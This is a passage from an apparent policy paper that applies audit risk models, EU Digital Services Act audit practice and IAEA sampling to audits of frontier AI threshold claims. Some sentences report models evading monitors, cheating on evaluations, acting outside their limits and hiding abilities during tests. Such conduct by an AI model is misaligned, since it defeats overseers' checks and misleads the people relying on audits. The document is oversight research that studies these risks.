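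A corrected claim is fairly easy to check. The developer can concede that its model has crossed the threshold, which makes the new claim true. It is harder to check whether strengthening a safeguard has made the original claim true. If the auditor signs all 350 claims after such fixes and 10% of the fixes fail, 35 more false claims get a clean opinion and the reader's risk rises to 8.5%. In this example, if more than 7.7% of fixes fail, refusing the claims is better than allowing fixes without checking them.

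Retesting after the fix solves most of the problem. If the auditors catch seven-eighths of the 35 failed fixes and refuse to sign those claims, about four get through and the reader's risk is 5.6%. The new tests have to differ from the old ones, because a developer could train a classifier to block the ten wordings that got past it while an eleventh still worked. An auditor who only repeated the ten would pass that fix.

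The 7.7% figure applies to reviews where the developer abandons a claim after an unfavourable finding, or uses a contractual right to keep the finding from the public. Readers then see only the clean opinions. To tell which figure applies, they would need to know how many reviews began, how many ended in a published opinion, and what the developer changed during each review.

### When the three risks rise together

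The risks can be multiplied even if they are not independent, provided that each is conditional on the steps before it. Control risk must be the chance that controls miss a misstatement that exists, and detection risk the chance that the auditor misses one that the controls missed. The sampling appendix that the PCAOB kept from SAS 39 defines the risks of the auditor's own tests in this way, although it also calls the risks "independent". The product is wrong when an auditor estimates each risk from separate evidence and ignores what the risks have in common.

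Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are hard cases, and that inherent, control and detection risk are each 90% for those claims and 10% for the other 900.

| Claims | 100 hard cases | 900 ordinary cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False before controls | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Still false after controls | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Missed by the auditor | 72.9 | 0.9 | 73.8 |

The true audit risk is 7.4%. Each of the three risks averages 18% over all 1,000 claims, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6%, almost 13 times too low. An auditor with a 5% target who used the averages would do no testing, because the average inherent risk times the average control risk is already 3.2%.

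The correct factors are 18%, 50% and 82%, which multiply to 7.4%. Detection risk is 82% because nine in ten of the false claims that get past the controls are hard cases. Researchers who planted flaws at random across all 1,000 models would measure a detection risk of 18%, which is accurate for a flaw in a typical model but far too low for the flaws that an auditor most needs to find.

The size of the error depends on how extreme the hard cases are. If the three risks were each 50% in those cases, and about 14% elsewhere so that the averages stayed at 18%, the true audit risk would be 1.5%. An auditor who recognises the hard cases can also work harder on them. Cutting detection risk from 90% to 5% in those 100 cases alone would lower the overall audit risk from 7.4% to 0.5%.

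### Evidence of dependence in financial audits

In 1983, Cushing and Loebbecke made the best-known case against treating the risks as independent. According to Prinsloo, their paper describes three ways in which the other risks depend on a company's controls. Good controls prevent errors as well as catching them, so they lower inherent risk. Analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, rely on records that may be wrong because controls are weak, or that someone may have adjusted to look normal. Detailed tests of transactions also work better on reliable records. Cushing and Loebbecke concluded that ignoring these links could expose auditors to much more risk than they intended, and recommended using the formula only for planning.

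The three risks would be linked in similar ways in an AI audit. A developer with poor records of its evaluations is more likely to publish a wrong result, less likely to notice it, and harder for an auditor to check. Prinsloo cites Morton and Felix (1991) as linking management's integrity to all three risks, and integrity would matter in the same way at an AI developer. An executive who wants a low score can influence which tests staff run, which results reach the board and which logs the auditor sees.

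Kinney doubted that anyone could even estimate inherent and control risk separately. He compared this to asking a security worker at Kansas City's airport how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks. The worker has never seen passengers without checks, and expecting to be checked affects what passengers choose to carry. Kinney preferred to ask only how likely it is that an aircraft leaves with a gun on board.

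Unlike the airport worker, AI evaluators can switch off a model's classifiers and test it without them. But they cannot observe how attackers would behave without safeguards, because attackers who expect to be caught may never try, or may use another developer's model. A claim about what a model can do is therefore easier to split into separate risks than a claim about how often people will misuse it.

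Studies of auditors' judgements give mixed support for dependence between inherent and control risk. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases with different inherent risk factors and control test results. Auditors who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher, which the researchers took as a sign that auditors recognise the dependence and allow for it. However, the study measured opinions about invented cases, so it could not show that the underlying risks move together.

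Prinsloo reports that Waller studied an audit firm's actual assessments in 1993 and found no significant association between inherent and control risk. Waller also found that auditors mostly set control risk at the maximum, probably to avoid the work of testing controls. Because the control risk assessments hardly varied, they could not show much association with inherent risk, so the result is weak evidence that the two are independent.

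Auditors' risk estimates may also be unreliable. In a 1988 study by Daniel that Prinsloo describes, auditors' estimates of the separate risks multiplied to about 1%, while their direct estimates of audit risk were about 5%. Daniel suspected that the 5% came from firm policy or from examples in the literature. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), the model will not produce proper results unless auditors consider its components in relation to each other. In practice, an auditor should record control risk assuming the claim is false, and detection risk assuming the claim is false and the developer has not caught the error.

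### Capability as a common cause

In frontier AI, a model's capability could raise all three risks at once. A more capable model is likely to be closer to a threshold, so a claim that it is below the threshold is more likely to be wrong. It may also be better at getting past the developer's controls and at distorting the auditor's tests. Astra evaded monitors in OpenAI's tests, and Sol cheated when METR tried to measure it.

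Auditors would probably estimate the risks from earlier models, because those have a record. Suppose each of the three risks was 10% for the earlier models, giving a joint risk of 0.1%. If a more capable successor raised each to 30%, the joint risk would be 2.7%, or 27 times as high, because all three estimates would be too low by a factor of three.

This argument has several weak points. One is that the chance of a false claim does not keep rising with capability. Once a developer concedes that its model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, it no longer claims that the model is below that threshold. But it still has to claim that its safeguards work, and it may soon have to make a new claim about a higher threshold.

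Some controls do not depend on the model they protect. A classifier is a separate program, and a developer can put a strong one in front of a very capable model. The developer and the auditor can also use capable models themselves, for example to review more logs than a human team could read. If the tools for checking improve as fast as the models, capability might not raise control or detection risk.

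The few comparisons between models do not show a simple pattern either. METR caught Sol cheating more often than other public models, yet in AISI's exercise Sol acted outside its limits much less often than Mythos 5. These results are compatible, because cheating on a test and attacking outsiders are different behaviours. They suggest that training and test conditions matter as well as capability.

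A better test would plant the same flaws in models of increasing capability, with the developer's controls running, and record how often the controls and the auditors each missed them. If both miss rates rose together, that would be evidence of a common cause. AuditBench cannot provide this evidence because all its models are versions of one model.

An auditor does not have to wait for that experiment, because dependence between the risks is misleading only when the auditor averages over their common cause. In the earlier illustration, multiplying the three 90% risks gives the right answer for the hard cases. The auditor could therefore assess a model that is much more capable than its predecessors separately, set all three risks higher for it, and lower them only when tests of that model justify it.

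### A formula that guides judgement

Standard-setters do not claim the formula is exact. The PCAOB's appendix gives it as AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, where AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other tests miss a misstatement and TD is the risk that the detailed tests miss it. It also states that the model is not meant to capture everything that may affect each risk.

Waller objected to this kind of defence. He argued that policy on audit risk should rest on a rigorous foundation such as probability theory, and a formula with multiplication signs does encourage people to treat the answer as a probability. But the defence describes practice fairly well. Surveys that Prinsloo cites found that in 1976, 29% of practitioners tried to quantify the risk of missing a material error, and the share had not risen by 1984. Most auditors rated risks in words such as "high" and "low". In a 1993 experiment,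 auditors who gave control risk as a number put it lower than those who described it in words.

The formula is a safer guide to adding tests than to removing them. When inherent or control risk is high, it calls for more testing, and dependence between the risks strengthens the case for it. When both look low, it allows less testing. In the PCAOB's table, if control risk is 10% and the other tests have a 50% chance of missing a misstatement, the auditor may not need detailed tests at all, even with inherent risk at 100%. But if the same hidden factor makes the controls and the other tests fail together, the detailed tests are most needed in the cases where the formula allows the auditor to skip them. An auditor of a threshold claim could follow the formula when it calls for more testing, but set a minimum that favourable estimates cannot reduce.

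Shafer and Srivastava offered a different defence, which changes what the numbers mean. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* explains that they showed each risk in the American formula can be a "plausibility" instead of a probability. Plausibility comes from the theory of belief functions, which distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it. A plausibility of 100% that a claim is false means only that the auditor has no evidence yet that it is true.

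Treating the risks as plausibilities explains how an auditor can set inherent and control risk at the maximum and still sign. If both were probabilities of 100%, the claim would certainly be false, and no clean test could justify signing. A plausibility of 100% means only that the auditor has not started collecting evidence. A test that gives 95% support to the claim then reduces the plausibility of error to 5%, the same result as the formula. For a new model with no record, plausibility better describes what an auditor knows.

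A regulator may want to know how many such opinions will be wrong, but a plausibility of 5% does not mean that 5% of them will be. The simple formula also assumes that all the evidence supports the claim. A review of a frontier model is likely to find some results on each side, such as a passed laboratory test and a successful attack on a classifier, which complicates the calculation. Changing the meaning of the numbers does not remove dependence either, so two tests with the same hidden flaw still should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

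### How low audit risk would have to be

The PCAOB lets auditors judge how much audit risk to allow, based on the risk of a material misstatement, the cost of reducing that risk and the effect of possible misstatements on readers. The customary 5% suits a company's accounts because a wrong opinion costs investors a limited amount of money. A threshold claim seems to call for a much lower figure if an error in it could conceal the means to kill a million people.

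The auditor has to separate the risk of a wrong opinion from the risk of an attack. A wrong opinion usually doesn't lead to an attack, because an attacker still has to find the model's dangerous ability, get past the remaining safeguards and carry out the attack. The risk that a false claim goes unnoticed and then leads to an attack is the audit risk multiplied by the chance of an attack given that a false claim has received a clean opinion. The second factor has to be conditional because the product is a joint probability.

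| Audit risk | If 1 in 1,000 such errors leads to an attack | If 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

These figures are illustrative. If a regulator limited the risk of catastrophe to one in a million per release, the audit risk would have to be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, depending on how attackers behave. Nobody has measured that, so the auditor would need someone else's estimate to derive the right audit risk from the limit.

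Nobody can infer the risk of an attack from audit risk alone, since a truthful report about a dangerous model has almost no audit risk. A wrong audit opinion adds less to the danger if the developer would have released the model anyway, and more if the developer's board relies on that opinion to relax the safeguards.

The chance of at least one wrong opinion also grows with the number of audits. If five developers each released three models a year and an auditor accepted a 5% joint risk for each release, that chance would be about 54% a year, assuming independent errors. At a joint risk of one in 10,000, it would be about 0.15%.

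Suppose, then, that the auditor aims for an audit risk of one in 10,000. Dividing by inherent and control risk gives the detection risk the auditor can allow:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk for a 5% target | Detection risk for a target of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 500 |

In the worked example, the auditor can miss at most one in 4,000 of the false claims that get past the developer's controls. If the target applied to the reader's risk instead, and the auditor signed none of the false claims it found, the limit would be about one in 6,700.

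If each test had a 5% chance of exposing a flaw and the method could reveal every flaw, 162 tests would be enough to meet the 0.01% audit risk target, compared with 41 for a detection risk of 12.5%. But if the method could never reveal 1% of flaws, audit risk could not fall below 0.4%, which is 40 times the target. Audits of models with planted flaws have missed far more than 1% of them.

Showing that an auditor had reached a detection risk of one in 4,000 would also be impractical. For 95% confidence, a team would have to find about 12,000 independent planted flaws without missing any. If each flaw took 48 person-hours, the time spent per model in the sandbagging game, the work would take about 575,000 hours, or about 320 years for one person working full time.

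Several teams could in theory share the burden. If three teams each missed 6.3% of flaws and their misses were independent, only one flaw in 4,000 would escape all three, and each team could support its own figure with 47 planted flaws. The one-in-4,000 figure depends almost entirely on that independence. Teams that use the same tools, read the same papers and receive the same access from the developer will probably miss some of the same flaws, and 141 planted flaws are too few to show that fewer than one in 4,000 escapes all three teams.

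The more realistic way to reach a very low audit risk is to lower inherent and control risk. If detection risk stays at 12.5%, the chance that a false claim reaches the auditor must be below one in 1,250. That may be achievable for a small model that fails at the simplest laboratory tasks, where the result is far from the threshold and several kinds of evidence agree. No auditor could justify such a figure for a leading model whose developer is itself unsure which side of the threshold it is on.

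## How audits of online platforms under the Digital Services Act used these concepts

The European Union already requires auditors to apply materiality and the audit risk model to harms not measured in money. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and public health, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits and writes inherent, control and detection risk into law.

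### The audit risk model in law

Article 2 of the regulation defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error, deliberate or not, in what the platform tells the auditor or in the testing environment it provides. An auditor of an AI developer would need the part about testing environments, which a financial auditor seldom needs because a ledger does not change when someone tests it. If a developer gave the auditor a copy of its model with a stricter classifier than customers get, the copy would be a misstatement even if every written statement were accurate. Because the definition includes unintentional errors, it might also cover a model that hides its abilities during tests without the developer's knowledge.

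The definition of materiality is less helpful because it is circular. It sets the threshold at the point beyond which deviations or misstatements "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions", but the auditor needs the threshold to reach those conclusions. In accounting, the test is instead whether an error would change a reader's decision. The European Commission expects audits to inform regulators' supervision, so an auditor could avoid the circularity by asking what a regulator would want to know.

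The three risks are also harder to combine than they are in accounting, because inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks a rule, while control risk and detection risk concern misstatements. A platform that openly admits to ignoring a duty has broken the law but misstated nothing. Multiplying the three risks would therefore combine the chance of a breach with the chance that a false statement goes unnoticed. The regulation gives no formula, so auditors do not have to multiply them, but the definitions remain inconsistent.

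The regulation defines audit risk as the risk of any incorrect opinion or conclusion about compliance, including wrongly failing a platform. The international auditing standards define it more narrowly, leaving out the risk of wrongly finding that sound accounts are misstated. The broader definition suits a regulator, who needs to know how often auditors make each kind of mistake before relying on a pass or a failure.

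Article 9 requires a separate analysis of the three risks for every duty. The auditor has to complete it before starting any procedures and update it if new evidence materially changes it. The analysis has to consider the probability and severity of the platform's exposure to crises and unexpected events. According to a recital, one of the paragraphs that explain the regulation's purpose, auditors should consider severity independently of probability. An auditor who follows this would keep a very severe event in the analysis even if it is unlikely, whereas a financial auditor might drop it.

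Article 10(2)(a) requires the auditor to describe the materiality threshold it tolerates, in "qualitative or quantitative terms, as appropriate", as part of a method designed before the procedures begin. The report must also disclose later changes to the method. By contrast, AI developers rarely publish a figure for their safety margins, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed a margin after seeing the results.

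The regulation also requires platforms to give auditors all the data they need, along with access to staff, premises, algorithms and testing environments. Outside assessors of AI developers still negotiate such access contract by contract. Platforms also may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

### Sampling and tests of algorithms

Article 12 requires auditors to choose samples that minimise detection risk and represent the data. They must consider changes to the service during the year, the effects of personalisation, and particular groups such as minors. They must also explain their choice of samples in the report.

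A representative sample will contain few examples of a rare failure, but sampling a group separately makes it easier to find harms that mainly affect that group.

Recital 25 deals with applications built on large language models, such as chatbots inside a platform. To judge whether the platform has mitigated all the relevant risks, the auditor should first assess its controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, such as analysing how algorithms interact, reading logs and testing the system in a simulated environment. Another recital mentions adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail.

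These suggestions are stronger than the binding text. Article 10(5) requires auditors to test a platform's controls and analyse evidence of compliance with every duty. It requires direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. An auditor with no doubts about a chatbot could therefore finish the audit without trying to make it misbehave. This rule would work poorly for a threshold claim, because the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody has reason to suspect.

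### The threshold for a duty that auditors can count

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) audited Google's five designated services for the year from June 2024 to May 2025. Its report on the Play app store, which Google (2025) published, shows how an auditor filled in the concepts that the regulation leaves open. For each duty, EY would find a material problem in either of two cases:

- a control was not suitably designed and working effectively for at least 95% of the year
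- the actual or projected error was more than 5%, or there was some "other material qualitative variance"

Article 16 of the DSA, on reports of illegal content, suits this threshold because an auditor can count the reports and the platform's replies. EY reached a separate conclusion on each part of the article:

| Duty under Article 16 | What EY found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a way to report illegal content | For five months, some users of the Android app could not report e-books and audiobooks there, but other routes worked | Positive with comments |
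| Confirm receipt of a report | The automatic message failed at an immaterial rate | Positive |
| Tell the person the decision and how to challenge it | Two of 30 decisions did not explain how to challenge them | Negative |
| Handle reports in a timely way | The platform handled more than 80% within ten business days | Positive |

Two errors in 30 is 6.7%, above the 5% limit. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 22%. If the true rate had been exactly 5%, a sample of 30 would have contained two or more errors about 45% of the time. The negative conclusion was therefore consistent with EY's rule, but it is weak evidence that the platform's true error rate was above 5%.

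The first row shows that EY did not apply the percentage mechanically. The reporting option was missing from 1 January to 31 May, which is 41% of the year, while the threshold allows a control to fail for about 18 days. EY considered the effect on users, who could report the same content through other apps or a web form, and reasonably concluded that the platform still complied in all material respects.

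### How much the samples could show

The Google Play report also gives EY's rules for sample sizes. When EY relied on several controls, or on controls combined with other evidence, it might test 10% of the occurrences, with a maximum of 25 for populations above 250 and a minimum of five for populations below 50. When it relied on direct tests alone, or had only one control to test, it expanded the sample, for example to 60, or carried out additional procedures.

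By the zero-failure formula, samples of these sizes support the following conclusions if they contain no errors:

| Items tested without an error | Failure rate ruled out, at a 5% risk | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above 11.3% | 28% |
| 40 | Above 7.2% | 13% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% | 5% |

A sample of 60 matches the 5% threshold almost exactly. A sample of 25 is too small to match it, but EY used that size only where other evidence added support. Small populations are harder to test by sampling. If a control operated 40 times in the year and failed once, a random sample of five would have a one in eight chance of including the failure.

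If EY found one error that it considered random, it tested more items, for example another 15 after a sample of 25. If it considered the error systematic, it stopped testing and recorded non-compliance. An AI auditor should treat one dangerous answer as a systematic error, because an attacker can reuse the wording that produced it.

### The same threshold for threats to life

EY applied the same 95% and 5% limits to every duty in the report, from publishing a contact address to telling the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18 of the DSA). The platform's systems automatically report confirmed child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. EY considered the year's errors in these reports immaterial because they affected fewer than 5% of confirmed cases.

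If there had been, for illustration, 10,000 confirmed cases, a rate below 5% would have allowed up to 499 errors. The platform had set up alerts to tell staff when a report failed to send, so a failed report was not necessarily lost. EY also checked samples of reports and found that the system had sent them promptly. Even so, under the threshold, a failed report about an abused child counts the same as a late confirmation email. The clause about qualitative variance would have let EY be stricter, but EY did not use it to set a lower limit for this duty in advance.

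A percentage measures errors against the number of cases, but the harm depends on what each case concerns. Monetary unit sampling partly solves this problem in accounting, but EY explained that its compliance tests had no amounts, because each item either had the required attribute or lacked it. If an auditor of an AI developer copied the 5% limit, the auditor could pass a classifier that missed one dangerous request in 25.

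### One negative conclusion

Under Article 8 of the regulation, the auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. These conclusions determine the overall opinion, which Article 8(6) makes negative if the conclusion on any duty is negative.

Google objected to this rule in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). EY had audited 352 duties across the five services and found compliance in all material respects with 331 (94%), but all five services received a negative opinion. Google argued that this "binary standard" gives an inaccurate view, because a negative conclusion may concern a gap in documentation, an isolated event or a problem the company has already fixed. Google said it had fully remedied 18 of the 21 negative findings, including 11 during the audit.

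A simple calculation supports part of the complaint. Each service had about 70 audited duties. If each duty independently had a 94% chance of passing, a service would have only about a 1% chance of avoiding any negative conclusions. Each duty would need a 99% chance of passing for the service to have an even chance of a clean opinion. If nearly every platform receives a negative opinion every year, a regulator can learn very little from the opinion alone about which platform to investigate.

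The 94% figure is not much better, because it counts every duty equally. One of Google's negative findings was that Google Shopping had not provided a concise summary of its product ratings policies. A platform that complied with 69 of 70 duties but failed to report threats to life would score 98.6%. As with Samadi's weighted scores for safety documents, the total can be high even when the most important item fails.

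EY softened the rule by combining terms from financial auditing with those of the Digital Services Act. It called its overall opinion "Qualified (Negative)" and wrote that Google Play complied in all material respects "except for" the matters it described. In its key to the individual conclusions, EY distinguished a negative conclusion about partial non-compliance from one that would be adverse in a financial audit. Readers who go beyond the overall opinion can therefore see how serious EY thought the problems were.

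The rule in Article 8(6) makes more sense for a short list of claims on which a decision depends. For example, a developer might claim that its model stays below a biological weapons threshold and that it has secured the model's weights. If either claim fails, the auditor should not give a clean opinion on the two together. If the list also included the format of the developer's reports, almost every audit would fail under the same rule.

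Under Article 8, an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on a duty with reasonable assurance must explain why in the report, but the missing conclusion does not make the overall opinion negative. On a literal reading, a platform with no conclusion on one duty, a positive conclusion with comments on another and no negative conclusions would still receive an opinion of "positive with comments". A financial auditor in the same position would have to consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Audits of catastrophic hazards should not copy this rule, because the claims that nobody can test are likely to include the most important ones.

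EY's contract with Google excluded a duty from the audit if the two agreed that it fell outside EY's experience and EY could not address it. But the Google Play report lists only three reasons for leaving a duty out: auditors do not assess it, it applies only once the Commission takes some action, or the conditions for it do not exist. Neither a lack of expertise nor an open investigation is among them. Excluding a duty because a regulator was already investigating it would leave out the one where readers have most reason to doubt compliance.

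### The threshold for systemic risk

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services "diligently", at least once a year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. EY used the same threshold for this duty as for Article 16, which was 95% of the year and a 5% error.

It is unclear what the percentage would measure, because a platform carries out one risk assessment a year and there is no population of assessments in which to find a 5% error. EY might have counted the statements that Google used to describe each risk. But if Google had listed 40 risks, for example, and left out a 41st, the omission would be about 2.4% of the total, which is below 5% even if the missing risk were the most serious. Only the threshold's unexplained clause about qualitative variance could catch such an omission.

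EY audited Google's risk assessment without calculating an error rate. The regulation lists what auditors must examine, including how the platform identified its risks, how it considered their probability and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. EY read Google's method, known as its playbook, and the completed assessment, and asked for reasons where Google had decided that a risk did not apply. It also examined board minutes, records of workshops with outside experts, and the score Google gave each risk.

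EY concluded that Google Play complied, with comments. It recommended, among other things, that Google document the reasons for its scores in enough detail to support "reperformance of risk rating as part of audit testing". The PCAOB ranks performing a control again as the strongest kind of test and asking staff as the weakest. EY had to ask staff to explain some scores further, so it had less independent evidence for those scores than it wanted. Google replied that it had refined the explanations for its 2025 assessment.

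When EY audited Google's compliance with the duty to assess new features, it found no case in which Google had judged a feature likely to have a critical impact. It then sampled the features Google had introduced, asked about each one in the sample, and agreed that none of those needed an assessment before launch. An AI developer makes the same kind of decision when it judges an update too small to need new safety tests. An auditor who sampled those decisions could easily miss an update that changed what the model can do, so it would be safer to review every update that altered the model's weights, tools or safeguards.

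### Risk ratings in words

The regulation requires the risk analysis to appear in the audit report, so outsiders can see how EY applied the model. Appendix 5 of the Google Play report rates the three risks for each duty in words, without percentages:

| Duty | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt of a report (Article 16.4), first rating | Low | Low | High |
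| The same duty, final rating | Low | High | Moderate |
| Explain decisions and how to challenge them (Article 16.5) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Give users full reasons for restrictions (Article 17.3) | High | Low | High |
| Report threats to life (Article 18.1) | High | High | Low |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | High | High | Low |

The last column shows the detection risk that EY was prepared to accept, so "Low" means more work. The ratings move as the audit risk model's formula predicts, and EY used the model to plan its work. For the duty to confirm receipt, for example, EY first planned to rely on Google's controls. After learning more about the process, it raised control risk to high, lowered the acceptable detection risk and added direct tests.

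For many duties, EY rated control risk as high without assessing Google's controls. It explained that controls existed but that testing compliance directly was more efficient. A financial auditor may do the same, but Article 10(5) requires tests of the controls over each duty, and EY's approach is difficult to reconcile with that requirement. EY said that it had followed the "applicable aspects" of the regulation. Because a high rating may only reflect EY's decision not to assess the controls, readers cannot use the ratings to judge how good Google's controls were.

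The rating for Article 17.3 shows the weakness of relying on favourable control ratings. Inherent risk was high, but because EY rated control risk as low, it accepted the same detection risk as if both had been low. It mainly tested the controls, by reading the code that generates the explanations and looking at a sample. That may be enough for a standard message that the same program produces every time. But a single favourable rating for controls should not remove the need to directly test a classifier that attackers are trying to defeat.

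The scale also does not account for magnitude. EY gave the duty to publish a report on content moderation the same three ratings (high, high and low) as the duty to assess systemic risks. An auditor of an AI developer would want to distinguish a claim that could hide a mass-casualty hazard from one that could hide a badly compiled table, and these ratings would not do so.

EY's "Low" rating for detection risk on systemic risks describes how much work EY intended to do. The chance that EY would miss a risk omitted from Google's assessment is unknown, because nobody deliberately left risks out to see whether EY would find them. Researchers can estimate how often auditors miss flaws in a model by planting some and counting how many the auditors find.

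### Standards that the platform writes

Much of the DSA uses words such as "timely" and "diligently", which an auditor cannot test without a more exact standard. Under the regulation, auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. EY said its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. It could accept a benchmark, accept it and recommend improvements, or find it insufficient.

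Google defined "timely" handling of reports as processing at least 80% of them within ten business days, unless special circumstances or another law applied. Up to a fifth of reports could therefore take longer without missing the benchmark, and EY's 5% threshold applied on top of that allowance. For systemic risks, Google's benchmark for acting "diligently" was its own playbook. EY checked both that Google had followed the playbook and that the playbook matched the DSA's requirements, but because Google wrote it, Google also decided where to look for risks.

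If an auditor considers a platform compliant but remarks on a benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments". An auditor who thinks a benchmark is lax but just acceptable can therefore express only mild criticism. EY warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques, including benchmarks, can produce materially different results. The same arrangement would let AI developers, who write their own thresholds and safety frameworks, lower the standard without risking a clean opinion.

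The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. EY provides financial audits and other services to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and buys advertising from Google on what Google describes as market terms. EY concluded that these purchases did not affect its independence. The regulation does not bar a company's financial auditor from doing the audit, but it directs platforms to consider in particular whether the auditor also sells them other services, such as advice on the controls it will assess. EY's contract limited the damages Google could recover to the fees paid over the previous 12 months for the services that caused the loss, except in cases such as fraud. EY accepted no responsibility to anyone else.

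More than 70 people worked on the audit. They collected evidence from 10 January to 27 August 2025, finishing nearly three months after the audited period ended. Gomez and colleagues estimated that major AI model releases are roughly 110 days apart. At that rate, a developer would release two models during one such audit.

An audit can also leave a company's fixes untested. EY found that YouTube had not prioritised three of ten reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. Google said that YouTube had improved the process in March 2025, but acknowledged that EY had not tested the new version in this audit. The next yearly audit could test it, but a year is a long time to rely on a company's word about a safeguard against a catastrophe.

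### Algorithms and events without precedent

Two limits in EY's report on Google Play bear directly on AI hazards. EY said it had examined only certain aspects of some of the platform's algorithms, as far as it needed to judge compliance. It therefore did not give an opinion, a conclusion or "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems.

EY inspected code for the recommendation system. For one sampled content moderation system, it read documentation and dashboards and found no significant change in performance during the year, measured against preset thresholds. This is evidence that the system did not get worse during the year, but it does not establish that the system was good enough at the start, because a system that missed the same share of illegal content every month would also show no change.

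The limit is defensible for a compliance audit, because a DSA auditor assesses whether Google met its duties, not whether every algorithm is sound. It would be much harder to defend in an audit of a threshold claim, which concerns the model and its classifiers. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run its tests, documented them and shown them to the board, but an opinion that gave no assurance on how the model or its safeguards work would leave out what the reader most wanted to know.

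EY also warned that risk assessment is inherently a matter of judgement that relies on known risks and expert opinion, so it may miss unprecedented events, which have little or no track record.

This is a fair description of what auditors can do, but the regulation asks them to consider crises and unexpected events when they plan the audit. The two are compatible because an auditor can test more carefully to allow for surprises and still be unable to confirm that a platform's list of risks is complete. A financial auditor can search shipping documents for unrecorded sales, but no such record exists for an event that has never happened.

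Auditors can look for omissions indirectly by comparing one company's list of risks with its competitors' lists, as the European Commission suggests when it tells auditors to draw on audit reports about similar services. They can also ask specialists who had no part in the assessment to write their own list first. Either method would reveal a risk that one company had overlooked and others had noticed, but not one that the whole industry had overlooked.

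The regulation distinguishes between duties to make an effort and duties to achieve a result, and directs auditors to adapt their methods to each. The duty to assess systemic risks diligently is mostly a duty of effort. A platform can search carefully for an unprecedented risk, miss it and still deserve a positive conclusion. A developer's claim that it has looked carefully for dangerous capabilities is similar, and an auditor could examine the search in much the way EY did. A threshold claim is about a result, so it is false if the model has crossed the threshold, however carefully the developer looked.

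## How nuclear safeguards and aviation treat errors that must not happen once

Nuclear inspectors and aviation regulators have dealt for decades with errors that must not happen even once. The inspectors still use the financial auditor's tools, including a threshold for what matters and an accepted chance of missing something that does. Aviation regulators set a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but they do not ask anyone to measure whether software meets it.

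### The amount that could make a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It calls this work "safeguards", a different sense of the word from the protections around an AI model. A state declares its material, much as a company prepares its accounts, and inspectors check the declaration.

The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. The figures allow for losses during manufacture.

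Nuclear inspectors look for small thefts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, the problem auditors call aggregation risk, but they do not treat every small discrepancy as a possible bomb. Some findings matter whatever the quantity, and financial auditors would call these material by nature. The IAEA's 2001 Safeguards Glossary, for example, lists denial of access to inspectors and tampering with IAEA equipment as possible anomalies, alongside a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more.

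The agency also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should discover a sudden diversion. They depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
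| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For metal, inspectors could meet the goal and still arrive after the state had made the parts, though the state would also need time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The agency may set longer goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

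According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the first estimates of these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. They became customary, as the auditor's 5% did.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors usually check a random sample of containers. The agency's formula for the sample size is

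n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and r is the number of falsified items that would make up one significant quantity. Inspectors find r by dividing the significant quantity by the average amount in an item and rounding up.

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Four empty containers would hide 8 kg, so r is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing them, the sample is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5, which they round up to 88. The agency commonly uses three verification levels:

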